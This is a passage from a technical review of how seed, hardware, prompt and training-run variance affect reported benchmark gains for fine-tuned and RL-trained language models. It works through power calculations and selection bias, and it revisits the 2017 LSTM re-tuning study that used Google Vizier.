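Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature and top-p separately from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, holding the other fixed. A model's average score moved by up to 15 points with temperature and up to 8 with top-p. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but more variation between seeds.

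Some of this movement is luck, because each average rests on ten seeds and has a standard error of about 1.7 points on AIME'24. By chance alone, eleven equally good settings would show a gap of about 5.5 points between best and worst, and the largest such gap among nine models would be 7 or 8 points. The 8-point gap for top-p could therefore be noise, although most models did score higher as top-p rose. The 15-point gap for temperature is well beyond what noise would produce.

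The evidence that hardware affects scores is weaker than it looks. When the same models were run on five computing clusters with different GPUs, AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. With ten seeds per cluster, the largest gap among nine models would be about 6 points even if hardware made no difference. Hardware could plausibly change individual answers, since different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference can change one token and so everything the model writes after it. But this should act much like a new evaluation seed, without favoring right or wrong answers.

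The comparison of scoring programs has the same problem. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6 with both programs, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2 with one and 17.7 with the other. Each figure averages only three seeds, so the standard error of the 4.5-point gap is about 4 points.

Prompts and length limits are more serious because they change the expected score. Models scored lower without the chat template (the fixed formatting used in their training) and when a limit on output length cut off their reasoning. Averaging over seeds doesn't correct either problem.

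### Reported and re-scored gains

In the second half of the study, the group re-scored a longer list of published models on identical rented machines. It used one scoring program, the chat template suited to each model, and ten evaluation seeds for the AIME and AMC tests. The table shows four models that other teams trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning. The ± values are standard deviations across seeds.

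| Model | AIME'24, as reported | AIME'24, re-scored | AIME'25, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | – | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 ± 4.6 | 26.5 ± 3.7 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |

All four scores fell on re-scoring. Open-RS3, which had the highest reported score, ended one point above the model it started from. Luck in the evaluation seeds can't explain its drop, because with an average of 29.7 and a standard deviation of 4.6, even the best of a hundred passes would be expected to score only about 41. Something else in the original scoring must have differed, such as the prompt, the settings or how the team chose what to report. Chance could more easily explain part of DeepScaleR's 6.1-point drop, since the original figure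 averaged 16 passes and the new one ten, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.7.

DeepScaleR kept a gain of about 8 points on both AIME exams. FastCuRL kept gains of 7.6 points on AIME'24 and 4.2 on AIME'25, but only the AIME'24 gain was statistically significant at the paper's 1% level. The AIME gains of II-Thought and all three Open-RS models were too small to distinguish from noise.

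Hochlehnert and colleagues say that the improvements fall entirely within the range of the starting model's scores. That is true of single passes. DeepScaleR's 37.0 is 1.7 standard deviations above the starting model's average, so a single pass of the starting model will sometimes score that high by luck. But 37.0 is an average of ten passes, and the gap between the two averages is about three standard errors. Because the scores overlap, a team comparing one pass of each model could easily have missed the improvement or reported one that wasn't real. The overlap doesn't show that the models are equally good, and Hochlehnert and colleagues themselves single out DeepScaleR as a real improvement.

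The version published at COLM in October 2025 added models that further weaken the headline claim. Nemotron-RR, from a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, started from the same 1.5B model and scored 48.3 on AIME'24, a gain of almost 20 points. It was significantly better on all six tests in the study. DisCO-logL, another addition, gained 10.3 points on AIME'24, nearly five standard errors by a simple calculation, but the paper's table does not mark the gain as significant. One possible reason is that the significance test pairs the two models' scores by seed, which makes it less sensitive because scores with the same seed number are unrelated across models.

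Models trained with reinforcement learning scored lower on AIME'25 than on AIME'24, but this alone does not support the claim that they overfit to AIME'24. The starting model's score also fell, by 6.4 points. DeepScaleR's fell by 6.7, so its advantage over the starting model was about the same on both exams. FastCuRL's advantage shrank by 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.

Fine-tuning on a larger model's worked solutions produced far bigger gains, and the paper concludes that it is the more reliable method. OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 66.7 on AIME'24, while the general-purpose Qwen model it was fine-tuned from scored 12.3. Seed noise can't plausibly explain a 54-point difference. The two methods had different starting points, though. R1-Distill-1.5B had already been fine-tuned this way, so the teams that added reinforcement learning were looking for the remaining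 gains.

### What ten evaluation seeds can and cannot steady

The earlier version of the paper recommended at least ten evaluation seeds for small tests, and the conference version raised this to 30. The averages in the table above still use ten seeds. The paper's appendix shows how the variance of R1-Distill-1.5B's average AIME'24 score falls with the number of passes. The third column is the single-pass variance divided by the number of passes. The last column gives the score gap that two equally good models would exceed only 5% of the time.

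| Passes per model | Measured variance | Predicted variance | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | – | 17.5 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 2.3 |

Nothing special happens at ten. The variance follows the same $1/n$ rule as averages over training runs, and ten is where a gain of five or six points becomes detectable. A team that expects a gain of three points needs about 30. (The measured variance at 30 and 60 passes is lower than the formula predicts, probably because the researchers drew without replacement from a pool of roughly 130 passes, so large samples overlapped heavily.)

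A larger test set reduces variance more than repeating a smaller one. A single pass through MATH-500 had a variance of 1.2, about the same as the variance of a 30-pass average on AIME'24, which takes 900 answers rather than 500.

The ± 6.6 beside DeepScaleR's score is the spread of one model's results. The study includes no other model trained with the same recipe, so it can show that the released DeepScaleR model is better than its starting point but not what a second training run would score. In *Projected Distillation*, scores varied far more between training seeds than between evaluation seeds.

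### The best temperature for each model

Hochlehnert and colleagues advise researchers to find the best temperature and top-p for each model, then keep those settings for every test. They reason, soundly, that one shared setting can favor whichever model it suits. But the paper doesn't describe a separate set of problems for choosing the settings, and choosing the temperature on the test itself reintroduces selection bias.

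If all 11 temperatures were equally good for a model, the highest of the 11 ten-seed averages on AIME'24 would be about 2.8 points too high, because each average has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Re-running the winning setting with new seeds would remove that excess, except for any part that comes from a temperature happening to suit these 30 problems. Chance seems to have played some part in the published settings. The best temperature was 1.0 for Open-RS1, 0.9 for Open-RS2 and 0.5 for Open-RS3, although all three models come from one project and have the same starting point.

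This bias probably has little effect on the re-scored comparisons, because the starting model's settings were tuned too and both scores in each comparison rise by a similar amount. The bias also makes the drops from the reported scores more convincing, since tuning would push the re-scored figures up. The advice is riskier for a team that tunes its own model and copies the baseline's score from elsewhere.

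*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) re-scores many of the same models without choosing a temperature itself, using the settings each publisher recommended as of April 26, 2025. A publisher may still have tuned its recommendation on AIME. A team could also choose the temperature on AIME problems from earlier years and report the score on a later exam.

### Starting models with scores that are too low

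A reported gain is also too large when the starting model's score is too low, and repeating seeds does not reveal this error. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, examines seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers from 2025. It compares each paper's score for the starting model before training with the official figure from Qwen or a standardized one, such as the Tübingen group's. Prabhu also worked on the Tübingen study. In most of the papers, the starting model's score was far too low. In several, the trained model was worse than the properly scored starting model.

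They suggest that some of the training may mainly have taught models to handle the evaluation format. Prompts can matter that much. When Hochlehnert and colleagues put meaningless Latin filler text before each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored higher than with a prompt written for mathematics.

The problem may persist in newer work that reports error bars. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) gives means and standard deviations on AIME 2025 for a method that shortens models' reasoning. A model it calls DeepSeek-7B improved from 26.9 ± 3.9 to 39.0 ± 4.0, which is a large gain. But Hochlehnert and colleagues scored R1-Distill-7B, apparently the same model, at 39.0 on that exam with no further training. A tighter limit on output length could explain the lower baseline. The method also cuts the average number of tokens from about 11,200 to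 9,000, but the gain in accuracy depends heavily on which baseline is right.

The same paper describes its accuracy gains as statistically significant for every model. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 67.1 ± 3.7 to 70.4 ± 3.8, a gain that would need about ten evaluation passes per model to be significant at the usual 5% level.

### AIME-style tests in 2026

Small open models now score well above the 2025 results. Before the extra training, Qwen3-14B scored 67.1 on AIME 2025 and 96.9 on AMC'23, where it could gain only about one more problem in 40. AIME scores are still noisy, with standard deviations between 3.7 and 5.2 points for the models in that paper.

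*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which models learn from their own outputs, warns that a three-point gain from one evaluation pass is usually noise. It also reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory because the text was in their pretraining data, and that even a random training signal can raise scores on Qwen models, though not on two other model families. More evaluation seeds would reduce the noise but would not correct for either of these effects.

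Some teams make the test larger by pooling years. *TeamTR* (2026) combines AIME 2024 and 2025 into 60 problems, and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) uses all 90 from 2022 to 2024. If a single pass through 30 problems has a standard deviation of 5.5 points, it falls to 3.9 with 60 similar problems and 3.2 with 90. Pooling also reduces the variation that comes from which problems are in the test, which extra passes cannot do. However, older problems have had more time to end up in training data. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* found no exact copies of its test problems in its own 1,000 training problems, but that check doesn't cover the data previously used to train the starting models.

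Other teams choose newer problems. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, adds a set from the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. The problems are too recent for many models to have seen in training. The benchmark's organizers removed those without a checkable final answer, which left 33, so each problem is again worth about three percentage points.

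## Repeated training runs: how much the same recipe varies

Repeated evaluation shows how much one trained model's score varies, but to learn how much a recipe's results vary, researchers have to repeat the training. A second run usually takes as much compute as the first, so most fine-tuning studies compare one run of each method. A few recent teams repeated their runs and found spreads ranging from a fraction of a point to most of the scoring scale.

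### One recipe, three training seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to write out their reasoning in Greek. Accuracy on their Greek test of mathematics, commonsense and logic did not improve. They blamed the training data for several weeks and built five more versions of it, but none helped. Then they trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the training seed. They used greedy decoding, so the evaluation seed had no effect.

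| Training seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The three scores have a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. For a 1,000-question test, papers usually quote an error of about ±3.4 points, which describes how far the score would move if the test had different questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the variation between training runs at roughly twice that, which is fair. The range is 2.3 times the quoted error. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the matching standard error is 1.7, and the standard deviation between runs is 2.6 times that.

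Most of the drop came from logic. The average weights the three subjects equally, so the 20.6-point fall in logic accounts for 6.9 points of the 7.5-point drop between seeds 42 and 43. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model began to call them unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a change in the model's default answer, not a loss of reasoning ability.

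The reruns overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. They had credited differences in accuracy to better data selection, a better corpus or a changed training schedule, but each difference was smaller than 7.7 points. The finished paper does not recommend a corpus version, a data selection method or a choice of model by subject.

Noise on this scale also weakens claims that something has no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 15,607 training examples chosen for the structure of their reasoning with the same number drawn at random. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, and they concluded that selection has no effect. But each score comes from a single run. With a standard deviation of 4.4 per run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 6.2, so the result is consistent with a real effect of several points in either direction.

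Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept one accuracy finding, which is based on 15 runs. Models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6 over six runs, while models then trained on ordinary conversations as well averaged 66.7 over nine. The reasoning-only run scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings, and randomly shuffling the labels would produce a split this lopsided about 0.08% of the time. However, the runs also used different versions of the corpus. When they shuffled labels only within each version, just 16 arrangements were possible and the $p$-value rose to 0.125.

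The paper's main result held in all three runs. Each trained model reasoned in Greek, which the original model had not done in any of 1,000 answers, and a change that large is visible in a single run.

### From a spread to a number of runs

A team can work out in advance how many runs it needs. If it trains each of two methods $n$ times and single runs have standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap between the two averages has standard error $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, as derived earlier. The usual 5% test requires a measured gap of at least 1.96 standard errors.

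If the real gain is $\Delta$, the measured gaps scatter around $\Delta$, and 80% of them lie above $\Delta$ minus 0.84 standard errors. For the test to detect the gain 80% of the time (80% power), $\Delta$ must therefore be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

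Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calculates that small-budget reinforcement learning needs 16 runs per method to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. Solving the formula for the standard deviation gives $\sigma = \Delta\sqrt{n/15.7}$. Sixteen runs for 5 points imply a standard deviation of 5.05 points, and 99 runs for 2 points imply 5.02. Both agree with the 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1), or 5 points, that Verma states for runs with different seeds.

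Three runs of each method are too few to detect a 5-point gain reliably at this level of noise. A gap has to exceed 8 points to be significant, and a real 5-point gain produces a gap that large only about 23% of the time. When it does, the published gain is at least 3 points too large, an effect known as the winner's curse. One caption in Verma's book calls a 5-point gain defensible at three seeds, but the table under it, which fits these calculations, lists the gain as "suggestive" at three and "defensible" at 16.

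Verma warns that $\sigma$ has to come from independent runs, not from the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions.

Teams can also reduce $\sigma$. Verma found about a third of the usual spread when storing the weights in a 4-bit format, which cut the required seeds from 56 to about 7. The number of seeds required is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so a modest reduction saves many runs. Confirming a reduction takes many runs, though. If each spread were estimated from only three runs, chance alone would make one at least three times the other in about one comparison in five.

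Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the same calculation with 90% power. They needed about 11 runs per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, and both were more than they could run. Their estimate of $\sigma$ comes from three runs, so it is uncertain and has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take three runs per method at the low end of that interval and about 400 at the high end.

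The confidence intervals in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) account only for the choice of test problems, so the paper adds the variance between two seeds of the control run and bases no claim on a difference below about 0.03. This is sensible, but two runs give an even less precise estimate of the standard deviation than three. The 95% interval runs from under half the estimate to about 32 times it.

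### Recipes that barely vary

Some recipes vary much less between runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on programming-contest problems, rewarding programs that passed a set of automatic tests. They compared loose and strict test sets, and repeated three of these settings with three seeds each at two model sizes.

Models with 32 billion parameters solved problems in 61.7 ± 0.5% of attempts on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, after training on a loose set of tests, and in 61.6 ± 0.2% after training on the full set. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points in all three settings at this size, compared with about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters. Three runs can make a recipe look steadier than it is, but three settings that agree are better evidence, and together they put the true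 standard deviation at 32 billion parameters below about 1.1 points.

The spread can be even smaller in pretraining, where a model learns from general text before any fine-tuning. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text, with five models in each of three conditions.

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
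|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

A change of 0.008 in the loss moves perplexity by less than 1%. If the two sources of randomness acted independently, their variances would add and the first row would be about 0.0105. It is only 0.0082, so either source alone is enough to cause nearly all the variation. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work with the same finding. A small disturbance early in training sends a run along a different path, and the source of the disturbance matters little.

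*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) reports that the loss, measured in bits per byte, had standard deviations of 0.0002 to 0.0005 within groups of three training runs that lasted two to ten minutes. Increasing the training time from five minutes to ten lowered the loss by 0.06, more than a hundred times the largest of those standard deviations. At this scale, a single run is enough for all but the closest comparisons.

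### What makes the spread large or small

Accuracy tends to vary more than the loss across repeated runs, as it does across checkpoints. This is because one change in a model's behavior can flip many answers at once, as when the Greek model began answering "unknown".

Some measures can vary much more than others across the same runs. In the code experiments with the full set of tests, the overall solve rate had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, while the share of attempts on hard problems that failed through a wrong answer or a crash had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Part of the difference is probably due to there being only 123 hard problems. The trade-off Zheng and colleagues were studying is still clear, since that failure rate was 49.0% with the full tests and 37.5% with the loosest of the three test sets used in repeated runs.

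A shared starting point probably also reduces variation between runs. All the code runs at a given size began from the same fine-tuned model and used a very low learning rate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos later trained their released Greek model further by reinforcement learning with three different rewards, and the resulting models scored 77.2, 77.2 and 77.0. These three runs also shared one seed and one data order, which may have helped keep their scores close.

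In that experiment, the share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to between 2.5% and 5.6% after reinforcement learning. This share had ranged from 3% to 41% across the fine-tuning runs in the table of three seeds, so a single fall of this size would be weak evidence that the reward caused it. But the share fell under all three reward settings and stayed at 22% in a control run with random rewards, so the reward is a far likelier cause than seed variation.

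Model size doesn't predict the spread consistently. The 32-billion-parameter code models varied less than the smaller ones. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared fine-tuning methods on grade-school mathematics. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, varied more at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. At 1.5 billion, standard deviations ranged from 0.22 points for the steadiest method to more than 1.7 for the two least steady.

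Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that their model's mixture-of-experts architecture contributes to the variation between runs. Such a model contains many small subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. With a different seed, tokens may go to different subnetworks, so different parts of the model get trained. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on an ordinary model, so the idea remains untested.

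The training seed may also be a minor source of variation. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, retrained a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites from screenshots, crossing several training seeds with several draws of training data. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in each of three settings, and randomness in evaluation for almost none. In the hardest setting, the draw of training data accounted for 48%, and most of the rest remained even with the same seed and the same data. In a setting like that, repeating a run with new seeds but the same data would miss about half the variation.

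### What an average and its error bar can hide

The hardest setting used the job site Indeed, where the agent wrongly treated a filter for remote jobs as already on. Sahu and Pandey trained it to click the filter, then measured how often it clicked correctly on 21 test screens. Five runs with different seeds scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76.

The paper summarizes the five runs as 0.53 ± 0.35, but three mostly worked and two mostly failed, so none scored near 0.53. Sahu and Pandey repeated the setting ten times and tested whether the scores formed two separate peaks, with a $p$-value of 0.07. This evidence is suggestive, and they point out that it comes from one setting. They estimate that a run fails about 30% of the time. At that rate, a team that trains three models has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

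The Greek runs may follow the same pattern, with two near 76 and one near 69. In such cases a list of the individual scores is more useful than any average, and it takes only one line in a paper.

Sahu and Pandey give a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.63 for the Indeed repair. They computed it by pooling all 105 results, 21 screens for each of five models, as if they were independent. But the results of one model rise and fall together, so the evidence consists of five runs rather than 105 separate clicks. An interval computed from the five run averages would stretch from about 0.05, which was the agent's accuracy before training, to 1.0. This wider interval is only rough, because it assumes a bell-shaped spread that these scores don't have.

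The figure after the ± sign can mean several things. Sahu and Pandey's 0.35 is the standard deviation calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by five, the number of runs. The usual estimate of spread from a sample divides by one less than the number of runs, here four, and gives 0.39.

The difference is larger with two runs. For DPO at 3 billion parameters, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports a standard deviation of 2.01 points from scores of 16.45 and 12.43. That is half the gap between the scores and equals the standard error of their average, while the usual sample standard deviation is 2.84. A reader who uses 2.01 as the spread of single runs in the power calculation will plan for half as many runs as needed.

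A recipe can also look stable because its seeds have no effect, so identical scores from different seeds are a reason to check the code. In the same study, the 0.5-billion-parameter models had three seeds per method, but only one method showed any variation because a bug kept the seed from reaching the training program. After fixing the bug, the team retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, and the results varied between seeds.

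Sahu and Pandey withdrew two of their own claims after replication. One was a curve showing how much training data a repair needs, and the other was that training could not teach the agent to click precise positions. They calculate that a typical published improvement from a single run would have the wrong sign about a third of the time if its runs varied as much as theirs. That error rate corresponds to a real gain of about 0.6 times the standard deviation between runs, or 3 points with Verma's standard deviation of 5 points.

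Variation between runs matters in itself when the score measures harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured harmfulness as the share the models fulfilled. After four epochs on the Dolly dataset, Llama-3.2-1B scored between 0.73 and 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 fulfilled requests.

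Some of this range comes from random sampling, because Fraser and colleagues generated the answers at a temperature of 0.7. Sampling gives each score a standard deviation of at most 0.02 over 440 requests, and five equally harmful models would typically span less than 0.05. Training probably accounts for a good part of the range. This case is the most extreme in the study, so the usual spread is smaller.

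Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, so the study's main conclusion doesn't depend on the seed. A smaller finding is less secure. Higher temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with one run could have concluded otherwise. The average over five seeds can also differ from the score of the one model a developer releases.

### Averaging over checkpoints as well as runs

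Some teams reduce noise by averaging the scores of several checkpoints near the end of a run. Zheng and colleagues averaged solve rates over the last four checkpoints of each run to compare their rewards. This estimates how a typical late checkpoint performs, whereas the weight averaging used in translation creates a new model.

Suppose runs of a recipe differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test scores of late checkpoints vary around their run's level with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A team trains three runs, each with ten late checkpoints that are equally good and whose scores vary independently. The team can report the results in three ways.

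| Score taken from each run | Expected excess | Standard error of the three-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | 0 | 1.44 |
| Average of the ten checkpoints | 0 | 1.19 |
| Best of the ten on the test set | +2.3 | 1.26 |

The best-of-ten score is 2.3 points too high. Its error bar is also smaller than the final checkpoint's, because the highest of ten draws varies less than a single draw, so a reader who judges by error bars will prefer the biased score. Choosing on validation data would remove the bias.

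Averaging more checkpoints does not remove the variation between runs. With three runs, the standard error would be 1.15 even with unlimited checkpoints, while six runs with one checkpoint each would bring it down to 1.02. In practice, nearby checkpoints are also correlated, so ten of them help less than the table suggests.

Verma describes choosing a checkpoint from too little data. A search agent's checkpoint at step 750 answered 66.7% of questions correctly on one collection and 41.7% on another, with about 36 questions from each. On 500 questions from each, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and the margins that had led to its selection disappeared. Averaging scores over a few neighboring checkpoints would have exposed some of this luck, since lucky scores rarely persist across several checkpoints, but the larger test would still have been necessary.

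Averaging scores over a window of checkpoints is fair only if the score has levelled off. In the pretraining experiments, models with strong weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) improved slowly for most of the run, then quickly near the end, and finished with a lower loss than models with the usual setting. An average over the later part of training would have understated their advantage, so Kim and colleagues advise judging such runs by their final performance alone.

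## LSTM language models re-tuned with a search tool

Repeating a training run does not show whether its settings were good. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested whether poor settings explained why the LSTM, then the standard language model, kept scoring worse than newer designs. When they tuned all the designs equally thoroughly, the LSTM scored best.

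### An old design and two newer ones

The standard model was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads text one word at a time and carries a memory $c$ forward, which it updates at every word:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot j_t$$

Here $j_t$ is new content, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its own last output. The gate $f_t$ controls how much old memory to keep, and $i_t$ controls how much new content to add.

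One architecture compared with the LSTM was the recurrent highway network, which updates its memory several times per word. The other came from neural architecture search (NAS), in which a reinforcement-learning program generated thousands of candidate designs and kept the one that did best on Penn Treebank.

Penn Treebank is a small collection of *Wall Street Journal* text without capital letters or punctuation, and has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Melis and colleagues also used Wikitext-2, which has about two million words of Wikipedia text and a vocabulary of over 30,000. They measured test perplexity on both, where lower is better.

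Published models differed in size, so the team fixed the number of parameters at 10 million or 24 million. For each design they tuned the learning rate, the weight decay, the share of parameters used to represent words, and three kinds of dropout (four for deeper LSTMs). Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to limit overfitting.

### How Vizier proposes the next trial

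The team searched with Google Vizier, the company's internal tuning service, which Golovin, Solnik and colleagues describe in *Google Vizier* (2017). The user lists the hyperparameters and their allowed ranges. Vizier proposes a setting, the user trains a model with it and reports the validation score, and Vizier uses all the scores so far to propose another.

To choose a proposal, Vizier fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the score surface, the unknown function that links settings to scores. For any untried setting $x$, the Gaussian process gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The prediction resembles the scores of similar settings, and the uncertainty is larger where the user has tried nothing similar. Vizier then proposed the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, $y^*$. For perplexity, this is

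$$\text{EI}(x) = \sigma(x)\left[z\,\Phi(z) + \phi(z)\right], \qquad z = \frac{y^* - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

Suppose the best perplexity so far is 62. Setting A has a predicted perplexity of 61.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and setting B has 63 with a standard deviation of 3. A's expected improvement is 0.54 and B's is 0.76, so Vizier tries B. B will probably do worse than the current best, but it might do much better, and a bad result uses up only one trial. A grid search doesn't use earlier scores to choose the next setting.

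Google has since changed the rule. *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the default now picks the setting with the best optimistic estimate, the prediction plus 1.8 standard deviations. In the example, this also favors B, whose optimistic perplexity is 57.6, against 60.6 for A. Used alone, the new rule would place many early trials in the far corners of the search space, where uncertainty is greatest, so Vizier at first only proposes settings near those it has already tried.

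Melis and colleagues ran about 1,500 tuning trials for a four-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters. In each trial on Penn Treebank, they computed validation perplexity every 100 steps and divided the learning rate by ten after 30 checkpoints without improvement. After the search levelled off, they took the checkpoint with the best validation perplexity and scored it on the test set.

### The ranking after tuning

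The table gives test perplexities. The published column shows the best earlier score that Melis and colleagues listed for each design, with the model's size in brackets. For the LSTM, the tuned columns show results for the depth with the best validation score.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, tuned, 10M | Penn Treebank, tuned, 24M | Wikitext-2, tuned, 10M | Wikitext-2, tuned, 24M |
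|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28M) | 59.6 | 58.3 | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24M) | 63.5 | 62.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 |
| Architecture search | 62.4 (54M) | 62.7 | 59.7 | 75.9 | 69.8 |

The LSTM ranked last in the published results. After tuning, a 10-million-parameter LSTM beat the published highway network by 5.8 points, and it beat the published NAS model by 2.8 points with less than a fifth as many parameters.

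Tuning also helped the newer designs, but less. At 24 million parameters, the highway network improved on its published score by 3.2 points, while the LSTM beat a slightly larger published model by 10.7. Melis and colleagues thought the highway network's developers had probably tuned it more to begin with, since extra tuning is almost unavoidable when developing a new model. They also could not rule out that their set-up favored LSTMs.

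The LSTM's lead over the NAS model is less secure than its lead over the highway network. The team tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but only one depth for each rival, so the LSTM had three chances at a good score. At 24 million parameters, the one-layer LSTM and the NAS model effectively tied on Penn Treebank (59.5 and 59.7), but the one-layer LSTM led by almost four points on Wikitext-2.

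Earlier papers had reused settings from another dataset for Wikitext-2. With settings borrowed from Penn Treebank, the one-layer, 10-million-parameter LSTM scored 83.2 on Wikitext-2, compared with 69.1 when tuned on Wikitext-2 itself. The tuned highway network and NAS model scored 79.5 and 75.9, so the LSTM would rank last of the three with the borrowed settings and first with its own.

Other set-up details mattered as much as the design. When the team stopped using one set of word vectors for both input and output, the 24-million-parameter LSTM got worse by 4.9 points, more than the 3.6-point gap between the published LSTM and highway network.

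Careful hand tuning could match a search tool. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, independently reached 57.3 on Penn Treebank and 65.8 on Wikitext-2 with a three-layer LSTM. They found their settings by trial and error and expected a finer search to improve the results. They left the LSTM itself unchanged but added some new training techniques, including averaging the weights from late in the run.

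On the third dataset, 100 million characters of raw Wikipedia, tuning did not overturn the published ranking. Melis and colleagues' best LSTM and best highway network both scored 1.30 bits per character, against 1.27 for the published highway network. They trained for only 14 epochs, about a tenth as long as the highway network's developers had. Merity's team later trained an LSTM of about the same size for 50 epochs and reached 1.232 (*An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, 2018). Tuning both designs equally is therefore not enough if the training is too short.

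### Retraining the winners

Melis and colleagues checked their winners for selection bias by retraining the best settings for Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 from scratch with new seeds.

The reruns varied by about 0.4 perplexity on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2. Runs with the same seed varied nearly as much when only the order of the GPU's arithmetic changed, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the source of a small disturbance hardly matters.

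The winners' validation perplexities were about one standard deviation better than the average of their reruns, which is roughly the advantage from picking the best of four equally good runs. If all 1,500 settings had been equally good, the advantage would have been about 3.4 standard deviations. Most of the settings were therefore too poor to win by luck, and most of the search's gain was real. The selection bias of about 0.4 points is small compared with the LSTM's lead over the highway network, and the rivals' scores probably contain a similar bias.

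Melis and colleagues concluded that a gap of 1.0 perplexity between two models is statistically robust. That threshold is slightly too low. If 0.4 and 0.5 are standard deviations, two single runs would have to differ by about 1.1 on Penn Treebank and 1.4 on Wikitext-2 to pass the usual 5% test. None of the large differences in the table depends on which threshold is used.

To test how sensitive the LSTM was to its settings, the team narrowed each hyperparameter's range to 15–25% of its full width around the best value. Most settings inside this region came within 3.0 points of the best perplexity. The team then estimated how many trials a grid search with five values for each of six hyperparameters would need to do equally well. The paper gives $6^5$, or nearly 8,000, but the correct count is $5^6 = 15{,}625$. That is about ten times as many trials as Vizier used, rather than the five times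 implied by the paper's figure. Even then, the grid search would only be expected to come within 3.0 points of the best perplexity, which is more than the 1.4-point gap between the best LSTM and the NAS model at 24 million parameters.

### The limits of the 2017 comparison

The benchmark measured only perplexity, so it does not show that the tuned LSTM would have written better text than its rivals. The experiments also ran only in TensorFlow, on datasets that are tiny by today's standards.

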